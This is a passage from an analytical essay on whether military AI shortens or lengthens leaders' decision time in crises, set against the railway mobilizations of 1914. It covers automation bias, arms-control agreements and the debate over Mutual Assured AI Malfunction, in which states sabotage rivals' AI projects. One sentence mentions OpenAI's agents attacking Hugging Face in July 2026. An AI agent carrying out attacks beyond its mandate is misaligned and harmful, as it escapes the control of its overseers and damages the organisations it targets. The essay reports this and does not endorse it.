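Experiments could supply some of the missing evidence. *Algorithmic Stability*, a CSIS study, ran crisis games in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security, and randomly varied how much they knew about a rival great power's use of AI. A similar experiment could give half the teams an hour to decide and the other half a day, with AI advisers for some teams in each group. If AI matters mainly because it leaves leaders less time to decide, the teams with an hour should escalate more often whether or not they have an AI adviser. If the advice itself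 pushes leaders towards force, the teams with AI should escalate more often even when they have a whole day.

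## Could AI give leaders more time instead?

Some people who worry about war at machine speed also think AI could slow a crisis down. Horowitz described how fear of a fast defeat might push governments towards hasty nuclear launches, but also set out the case that AI could give leaders more time. Both can be true, because AI can shorten the staff work leaders need before they decide as well as the time an enemy leaves them to do so.

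### An accounting of decision time

The following illustration uses invented numbers. An option stays open for a limited time, here called the window. Part of the window goes on detecting that something is happening, part on assessing what it means, and part on carrying out the order. Leaders can deliberate only in what is left:

decision time = window − (detecting + assessing + carrying out)

Suppose a government keeps its combat aircraft at a few large bases, and a rival starts preparing an attack that will be ready in 24 hours. The government can scatter the aircraft among smaller airfields, but it has to finish before then. Intelligence officers need 4 hours to notice the preparations and 10 to work out what they mean, and the squadrons need 6 hours to move, which leaves ministers 4 hours to decide.

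| Hours | No AI | Own AI speeds up assessment | Rival's AI shortens the window | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 24 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Detecting | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Assessing | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Carrying out | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Decision time | 4 | 11 | −8 | −1 |

AI that cuts the assessment to 3 hours gives ministers 11 hours instead of 4. But if only the rival has AI, and uses it to choose targets and plan its strike in half the time, the window closes before the officers finish their assessment. Ministers must then give up the option, order the move before they know what is happening, or authorize commanders in advance. If both sides have AI, the assessment still finishes an hour too late. The government's own AI could add at most 10 hours by shortening the assessment, since software does little to reduce the time crews need to fuel and fly the aircraft.

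In real crises, ministers can talk while their officers are still assessing, and many options get worse gradually. Joffre, for example, expected to lose ten to twelve miles of France for each day's delay. Leaders can also misjudge how much time they have. Until 31 July 1914, Bethmann Hollweg thought he had more time than he did because nobody had told him about the planned attack on Liège.

### Fast weapons and fast decisions

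Faster weapons shorten the time to respond to an attack, but they do not by themselves oblige leaders to decide quickly. A ship's gun has to fire at an incoming missile within seconds, whereas the government that sent the ship may have days to decide whether to fight. In October 1962 missiles could have reached their targets in minutes. Kennedy still deliberated for five or six days, because he feared losing the chance to act before the Soviet sites in Cuba were ready, and that chance seemed to last that long. In 1914 the troop trains ran at 30 kilometres an hour and the main German movement took about nine days, yet Germany gave Russia only twelve hours to answer its ultimatum.

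AI affects the speed of both warfare and decisions. Horowitz notes that other inventions, such as hypersonic missiles, speed up warfare too, but that with AI people may also hand their judgment to an algorithm. A government could therefore decide faster than its enemy's weapons require, simply because a recommendation is already on the screen.

### Where extra time could come from

Faster early warning is the most direct way AI could give leaders more time. Militaries worry that faster missiles leave less time between launch and impact, and Horowitz suggests that software could recover some of it by recognizing launches sooner. If a missile's flight time fell from 30 minutes to 15, and software cut the time needed to recognize the launch from 8 minutes to 2, leaders would recover 6 of the 15 minutes they had lost. Horowitz hopes they would use this time for the slower, more deliberate thinking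 that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2.

Leaders could also use the time to check whether a warning is false. Suppose that on a tense night the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000. A warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks, but also reports an attack on 1 per cent of nights without one. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9 per cent, because nights without an attack are far more common. If a second, independent system with the same error rates also reports an attack, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. If the second system reports nothing, the chance falls back to 1 in 1,000. Petrov had a check of this kind in 1983, when the satellites reported missiles and the ground radars did not.

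These invented rates show that a second source can be worth much more than a faster first one, but only if the two are independent. If one AI program combined the satellite and radar data and misread both in the same way, the second confirmation would add almost nothing.

AI might also let armies change their plans faster. The German army dropped its eastern plan partly because updating it took officers months of work each year. A timetable is largely a calculation about lines, stations and trains, which computers do well, and faster updates would have given Moltke one less reason to let the plan lapse. Software could also have helped settle Russia's 24 July dispute over partial mobilization. A program that listed every regiment, its reservists and its trains could have shown the ministers which reservists would end up in the wrong place.

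On the evening of 1 August, a new timetable would still have left the eastern stations without fodder and thousands of railway staff without instructions. Easier planning could also make force more tempting. If Sazonov had had a reliable way to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone, he might have used it earlier, and that would still have alarmed Vienna and Berlin.

The largest gain might come from weapons that an enemy can't easily destroy, because they lengthen the window itself. If the aircraft in the example could survive at their bases for thirty days, the 20 hours of staff work would hardly matter. Horowitz thinks uncrewed nuclear platforms could help countries with small arsenals, because uncrewed aircraft or submarines might stay out for months, while crewed ones have to return to base more often. But there would be no crew on board to stop an accident. Horowitz expects most governments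 to avoid such weapons if they reduced their control, though he admits that Russia's interest in them is a large exception.

### Too much trust, then too little

Whether AI gives leaders more time depends on how much people trust it. In his 2026 article, Horowitz argues that optimists and pessimists about AI and nuclear stability may each be right at a different point in a technology's life. He divides that life into three periods by comparing how well a system works with how well its users think it works.

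| Period | Users' belief | Likely mistake with a nuclear warning system |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | it works better than it does | officers accept a false alarm |
| Trust gap | it works worse than it does | officers ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm |
| Calibration | about right | both mistakes become less likely |

In the first period, enthusiasm exceeds what the technology can do. Relying too much on a calculator to split a restaurant bill does little harm, but relying too much on software that looks for missile launches is dangerous. Horowitz cites experiments by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored a set of instruments. Those with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those without one. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when their training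 and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

Another of his examples is weaker. He writes that the pilots of the Air France flight that crashed in 2009 trusted the autopilot over their own judgment. But the autopilot had switched itself off after the speed readings failed, and the crew then stalled the aircraft while flying it by hand.

In the second period the technology improves, but accidents and earlier disappointments have made people wary. Union generals in the American Civil War kept using muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were ready, which probably hurt their army. More recently, a survey suggested that soldiers calling for air support preferred aircraft with pilots to drones, even when both could do the same things. A military that distrusted a good warning system would lose the extra minutes the system offered.

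In the third period, experience brings expectations into line with performance. Horowitz's model resembles the "hype cycle" that the consulting firm Gartner uses to describe how businesses adopt new products. He does not claim that every technology passes through all three periods. DVD players, for example, improved and spread too steadily to fit the pattern. A bad accident can also set adoption back. He adds that a little distrust may be useful, because officers who doubt a good missile-warning system are less likely to act on its rare mistakes.

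The third period may never fully arrive for nuclear warning. Drivers learn how far to trust a navigation program because they find out every day whether it was right. Warning officers can learn how often a system raises false alarms, but not how often it would miss a real attack, because there has been none to detect. They would have to rely on simulations for that, and a new version of the software could make much of what they had learned out of date. Horowitz recommends training and education for everyone who uses the systems, from warning officers to senior policymakers. Telling users how well a system has been tested can change their behaviour, as it did among the West Point cadets who were readier to follow a well-tested adviser. How far that trust is justified depends on the quality of the tests.

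In Horowitz's account, a state's confidence in its second-strike capability still matters most, because a state that doubts that capability has more reason to gamble on AI. Together with the three periods, this suggests that the most dangerous case is a government that doubts its own forces and trusts a new technology too much.

Russia fits this reasoning less well than North Korea or Pakistan. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, including submarines, so it should be confident that it could retaliate, yet it has announced the uncrewed Poseidon. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's conventional military weakness relative to the United States, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it means that confidence in retaliation cannot be the whole explanation.

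He considers several other influences, including the pace of progress. Fast progress could make warning systems reliable before many accidents happen, and slow progress could keep them out of service. The risk is greatest in between, when a system is good enough to attract buyers but still has serious faults. Much also depends on why the Cold War passed without an accidental nuclear war. People who credit luck have reason to fear any added complexity, while those who credit careful planning and training can hope the same methods will work for AI.

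### What armies do with the time they save

The political scientist Jon Lindsay gives a reason to doubt that military AI will perform as well as commercial AI. His 2023 article *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, which Horowitz draws on, argues that the success of automation depends on the institutions around it. Commercial AI does well where stable rules have already made the data regular and people agree on what they want the AI to do. A bank, for example, has years of loan records in the same format and a clear definition of a bad loan. War disrupts this regularity, and the enemy has a strong incentive to disrupt it further.

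On this view, AI should speed up some parts of an assessment much more than others. In July 1914 it could have counted the trains leaving Kiev and compared them with earlier years. But Berlin also needed to know whether Russia would fight or was bluffing, and no records existed that could have taught a program that. If judging intentions takes most of the 10 hours in the example, cutting the assessment to 3 hours is too optimistic.

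A different objection applies even if AI works perfectly. Armies may use the time they save to act sooner. Robert Work, the former US deputy defence secretary, valued "machine speed" because it lets a military decide and act before its opponent can respond. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that China's army wants AI for much the same reason. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

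This could cancel the benefit. In the invented example, the 24-hour window might consist of 20 hours of staff work by the rival and 4 hours of deliberation by its leaders. If both governments then adopt AI that saves 7 hours of assessment, the window could shrink by the same 7 hours that the first government saves.

- If the rival attacks 7 hours sooner, the window falls to 17 hours. The defender's staff work now takes 13, so its ministers still have 4 hours, exactly as before.
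- If the rival gives the 7 hours to its leaders, the window stays at 24 hours and both governments have 11 hours to think.

Neither side can see which of these the other has chosen. A government that guesses wrong may lose its aircraft on the ground, so the safest guess is that the rival will hurry. Governments whose forces could survive an attack have much less need to guess.

Moltke's behaviour on the morning of 31 July supports the objection. Satellite pictures would have given him proof of Russia's mobilization sooner than a red poster from the border did. Bethmann Hollweg might have used the extra hours to press Vienna again, but Moltke would have asked for the order earlier. Both men would have had the same evidence, and the result would have depended on which of them the Kaiser listened to.

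Liao also said that analysts still lack concrete scenarios in which AI errors start, worsen or prolong a war, and that they should develop some "before paying a terrible price".

### Agreements that protect time

Governments can try to protect decision time through agreements as well as technology. During the Cold War, rivals used confidence-building measures, such as notifying each other of military exercises, to make accidental war less likely. Marie-France Desjardins, whom Horowitz cites, divides these measures into four common kinds: sharing information, allowing inspections, setting rules for how forces behave when they meet, and limiting the readiness of forces.

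Limits on readiness lengthen the window, because an army that keeps its launchers in garrison needs longer to attack. Shared information and inspections shorten the time needed for assessment.

Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement used notification and information sharing to prevent misunderstandings between warships, and he thinks it slightly reduced the danger. A version for drones would face an extra problem, because an observer who sees a ship turn cannot tell whether software or a person turned it. A government whose drone fired by mistake would struggle to prove that it had not ordered the shot. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, and notes that a country may not want to reveal anything that could help its rival build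 more reliable weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi seem to have extended the Biden–Xi promise of human control, made in November 2024, from nuclear weapons to other military operations. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

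The evidence for this wider promise is thin. According to VOA, neither government put it in a written statement after the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi spoke only of working together to ensure "that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An Algorithm Must Not Decide on Life and Death") raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If only the operation needed approval, software could then choose thousands of strikes under that one approval.

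Even a precise promise of this kind would keep the decision with a human but wouldn't guarantee enough time to make it. A president with two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would still count as a human in control. Limits on readiness, or forces that can survive a first strike, would do more to extend those two minutes to an hour.

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

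The United States and China have also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was chaired by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who handled trade and finance rather than the military. Later that month, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "SI incidents" and Beijing wrote "AI incidents".

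On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 21 November the Taiwanese United Daily News reported that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

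A communication channel gives leaders more time only if the recipients believe the message. On 29 July 1914 the Tsar trusted the Kaiser's friendly telegram and stopped general mobilization. Sazonov's assurance to the German ambassador that day had little effect because German officers had reports that contradicted it.

The sender also has to know what has happened. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese target instead of Hugging Face in July 2026, US officials might have had nothing reliable to tell Beijing for the first several days, and Chinese officials would have had to decide for themselves whether the attack was deliberate.

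## In what ways is AI like the railways of 1914, and in what ways not?

AI and the railways are most alike in their origins, since businesses developed both mainly for civilian customers. Zeng builds a theory on this likeness. Armies took over the railways to do familiar jobs faster, such as moving and feeding troops. Zeng calls this "militarization", as distinct from the "weaponization" that produced the first nuclear weapons, which governments built in secret and only for war. Zeng groups AI with the railways, as Gavin had done with cyber weapons, because armies mostly adapt what companies have already made.

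A shared origin is weak evidence of how the two technologies would affect a crisis, so the table also compares them on six other properties.

| Property | Railways | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian origin | Prussia first moved an army corps by rail in 1846, on lines meant for freight and passengers | companies such as Google and OpenAI develop it mainly for paying customers |
| Need for supporting institutions | France had the trains in 1870 but nobody in control of the traffic | designers of an American missile defence in the 1980s could not test its software in realistic conditions |
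| Visibility to rivals | a British officer noticed new German track near Luxembourg in 1910 | a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, surprised American officials in January 2025 |
| Rigidity | the German staff took most of a year to prepare a deployment | programmers have flown out to US Navy ships to change software on the spot |
| Reversibility | the Tsar stopped a general mobilization by telephone, but German troops entered Belgium on the third day of theirs | a developer can halt a training run and resume it later, but cannot recall a model it has published |
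| Ownership | Prussia owned most of its lines, while private companies owned Britain's | private companies develop the leading American models |
| Whether a lead lasts | Germany had nine lines to France's four in 1870, but thirteen to its sixteen in 1913 | American and Chinese developers were probably only months apart in 2025 |

Railway mobilization was rigid in a way that software is not. A troop train needed a particular track at a particular minute, and an army that changed its plans could end up with its guns in one province and its horses in another. Software can run on any suitable computer, and stopping it leaves nobody stranded. Zeng expects AI to be rigid in another way, because a system trained on past wars may keep recommending what worked in them. That is plausible, but Zeng gives no example of it happening.

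### One task or many

Railways changed war mainly by moving people and goods. Staff officers could therefore sum up the effect of railways in one figure, the number of days an army needed to assemble, and compare it with the enemy's.

AI may never produce such a figure. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) studies how general-purpose technologies change military strength. These technologies have many uses across the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. The paper's main case is electricity, which strengthened armies and navies through many separate improvements, including searchlights, field telegraphs, radio and the electric firing of guns, and also made factories more productive.

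Few people at the time foresaw this. In 1911 an American magazine predicted that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from a distance. Bradley Fiske, a US naval officer who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices and did much to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use.

Zeng counts railways as a general-purpose technology too. Ding and Dafoe seem to disagree, because they cite the economic historian Robert Fogel's finding about American railways as evidence that even very important inventions usually do little for overall productivity. If they are right, AI is more like electricity than railways. In that case, no general could tell a chancellor what year the enemy's AI programme would make the war plan useless. That uncertainty might calm leaders or lead them to imagine the worst.

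Ding and Dafoe also argue that a general-purpose technology favours armies whose countries have the industry and the trained people to spread it. In their comparison of Britain and Russia before 1914, Russia nearly kept up in submarines, which needed a small group of specialists, but fell far behind in radio, for which it lacked skilled workers and had to import parts. One of the two Russian armies that invaded East Prussia had only twenty-five telephones, and Ding and Dafoe blame the same weakness for the uncoded radio orders that the Germans read. The comparison covers only one pair of countries, and haste also contributed to the Russian defeat, but it suggests that buying AI systems would not be enough to make an army good at using them.

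Railways needed trained staff as well, but armies could rely on a system already in daily use, an advantage they may lack with AI. The bridges, signals and drivers that carried troops in August 1914 had carried ordinary passengers in July, so planners knew what they could do. Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* describes how the computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American project to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. Parnas argued that programmers would have to guess what the enemy's warheads and decoys looked like, and that a war of thirty to ninety minutes would leave no time to repair the software in the field, which was how engineers normally made military software reliable.

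No army could rehearse a general mobilization either, and the German one still ran well. But in August 1914 the enemy could do little to disturb trains deep inside Germany, while an enemy would try to deceive a missile defence from the first minute. Parnas was writing about programs that people wrote line by line. Modern systems learn from examples, which removes some of his objections, but they still need examples of a war that nobody has fought.

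### The railway state and the AI companies

Before 1914, governments bought railways, subsidized them, told companies where to build or reserved the power to seize them. Governments now use looser versions of some of these tools on AI.

Data-centre policy in the United States mostly helps companies build where they already want to. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to make federal land available for them. China's approach is closer to that of France, where the state chose the railway routes. In 2022 China approved eight national computing hubs, partly to shift computing work from the crowded east to western provinces with cheaper power. The official reasons were economic, so the hubs are not obviously equivalent to strategic railways.

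Military contracts give the American government access to AI models, but not much say in how companies develop them. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In France before 1914, each large railway network had a permanent commission on which an officer sat with a senior manager of the network. The United States has the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies put defence orders first. It resembles the British law of 1871 that let the government take over the railways, but forty years went by after that law passed before the army and the railway companies began to write timetables together.

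Export controls have no real counterpart among the railways of 1914. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. From about 1900, French companies bought a third of their new locomotives from German factories. A government would also have struggled to slow a rival's railways, because many countries could make rails and engines, whereas only a few companies can make the best chips.

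The newest measure is the accord that Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) reports that it has no legal force. Unlike the railway commissions, which dealt with how an army would use the lines in war, the accord deals with how companies supervise themselves.

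American policy therefore looks most like Britain's before 1911, when private companies owned the railways and the government had emergency powers over them but no joint plan with them for a war on the Continent. Chinese companies are closer to the state. Jason Ross Arnold notes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that Chinese law requires them to help the government whenever it asks.

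### A lead that may not last

Germany's lead in 1870 came from track that any state with money and land could copy, and France had copied it by 1886.

Scholars disagree about whether rivals will catch up as easily in AI as they did in railways. Horowitz suggested in 2018 that AI from private companies might spread quickly and narrow the gap between armies. Zeng expects a lead in AI to last longer than one in railways did, because advanced chips and the power to run them are hard to obtain. Ding and Dafoe also expect stronger countries to keep their advantage, but because armies take a long time to learn to use a general-purpose technology.

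Part of this disagreement is about whether the lead means having better models or making better military use of them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Oscar Delaney estimated that American and Chinese models were probably only months apart. The two countries' armies could still differ a great deal in how well they use them.

Ding and Dafoe thought AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, if it followed the pace of electricity. In American manufacturing, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of installed power in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919, decades after the first practical dynamos. The reported American use of Maven against Iran in 2026 came well before the 2050s, but Maven is one targeting system, and Ding and Dafoe were describing a broader change.

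How long a lead lasts affects the motive for preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared that their war plan would no longer work once Russia finished its strategic railways, by about 1918.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI to create a similar fear. By superintelligence they mean AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A country that had it alone might invent weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear forces, so they expect rivals to act before that happens. A rival could hack a training run so that it fails without anyone noticing, or attack data centres openly, in the worst case with missiles. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

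The two cases differ in who has reason to attack. Germany feared losing an advantage it already had, while in the MAIM scenario the country that is behind fears that the leader will move out of reach. Both expect to be weaker later, so both have a motive for preventive war. The leader in AI could share Germany's fear if it saw its lead shrinking.

The country that is behind in AI would also have choices that Germany lacked, since Berlin had no quiet way to delay Russia's second tracks by a year. Hendrycks and colleagues propose responses that escalate from spying to hidden sabotage to open attack, so that governments can show alarm without starting a war. They also want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer civilians. French planners before 1914 did the opposite with railways, refusing to build lines that an enemy could exploit.

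### Objections to the sabotage argument

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that a threat to stop a rival's programme is believable. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, that laboratories guard their secrets badly, and that states could block the supply of chips for months or years. Their reply is more convincing about delaying a leading project than about stopping a whole country's research. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, also questions whether sabotage could prevent progress.

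Even a believable threat might not deter anyone. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued in an earlier essay that a government loses its programme whether it stops the work itself or suffers sabotage. Giving up therefore gains it little. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose being first is worth 100 to a government, the project costs 10, and the chance of escaping sabotage is *p*. A government that gives up before spending anything gets 0.

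- If sabotage destroys only the project, racing is worth 100*p* − 10, so the government races when *p* is above 10 per cent.
- If sabotage also brings a conflict that costs it 50, racing is worth 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) − 10, so it races only when *p* is above 40 per cent.

A risk of war makes the threat a better deterrent but also makes it dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even against a rival that won't stop, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky methods. But protection could make matters worse. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain.

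Mazarr's broadest objection is that the sudden leap MAIM describes probably won't happen. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no government faces a single moment of defeat. He also says that most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also appear to think the danger is much lower than Hendrycks and colleagues do. German leaders in 1914 could point to a building programme with a completion date, but nobody can give a comparable date for superintelligence, and a government might act on a wrong one.

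Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. That is partly fair, since a frightened government might attack even without a theory of such attacks. But governments can choose whether to make such attacks their policy. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while protecting their own societies and AI systems so well that neither expects to be at the other's mercy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or restricting it. Germany could have made a similar choice by following the elder Moltke's plan to stay on the defensive in the west. A government that trusted such a defence would have had less reason to fear the railways Russia was expected to have by 1918.

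A worried government could use a dispute over something else as its opportunity to act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

### What would count as mobilization?

In 1914 mobilization began with a signed order and public posters, and everyone knew roughly what would follow. An AI race has no equivalent step that governments agree on. A rival could watch for several signs, but most have innocent explanations.

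| Possible sign | Nearest equivalent before the war of 1914 | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| a country stockpiles advanced chips | new track towards the frontier | a national cloud-computing service |
| laboratories tighten security and data centres get defences | guards on railway bridges | protection against thieves and terrorists |
| leading scientists change jobs or stop publishing | officers recalled from leave | commercial secrecy |
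| AI systems take over the research on their successors | general mobilization | commercial competition |

Hendrycks and Khoja choose the last of these as the activity to deter. They call it "intelligence recursion" and define it as AI research that runs without people, unlike today's AI-assisted research. Like mobilization, it could quickly change the balance between rivals. But a government could order it without meaning to fight anyone.

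A dash to superintelligence would be much harder to see than a troop train. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the building looks much the same whether its chips are answering customers' questions or designing a new model. A rival would need spies, hackers or inspectors to tell the difference. Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China collecting chips for a cloud service, mistake this for a dash to superintelligence and order sabotage. Officials could also miss a real breakthrough, because better methods can replace some of the hardware. DeepSeek built R1 at much lower cost than leading American models, and officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also expresses doubt that great powers would recognize the critical threshold in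 time.

German intelligence made mistakes in July 1914, but its travellers could look for signs of mobilization at railway stations. An American agent would have to get inside a Chinese laboratory to check what its computers were doing, and could steal the research while there. AI Frontiers points out that the laboratory could hardly tell whether the agent had come to watch or to steal.

Governments could try to make the signs clearer by inspecting data centres and using devices that report where chips are. But they would also have to decide how secure the laboratories should be. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence by sabotage largely requires security that keeps out criminals and terrorists but lets rival states see in and interfere. Mazarr's plan for hiding and hardening AI systems would remove that access. Russia faced a similar choice in 1914, and it chose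 to conceal how far its army had mobilized rather than reassure Germany.

A rival's warning time would depend on how fast the research moved. David Abecassis, one of MAIM's critics, thinks intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months or years according to most projections. Nobody has observed the process, so both are forecasts. If it took a year, a government that noticed after a month would have eleven months to check its evidence and negotiate.

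If it took two weeks, the government would have to react to something earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and suggest that states could agree on earlier limits with a wider margin of safety. But most earlier signs, such as chip purchases and tighter security, are ambiguous. A government that reacted to them would be in much the same position as Moltke on 28 July 1914, when he treated Russia's preparations along the German border as the start of a war before Russia had ordered any mobilization.
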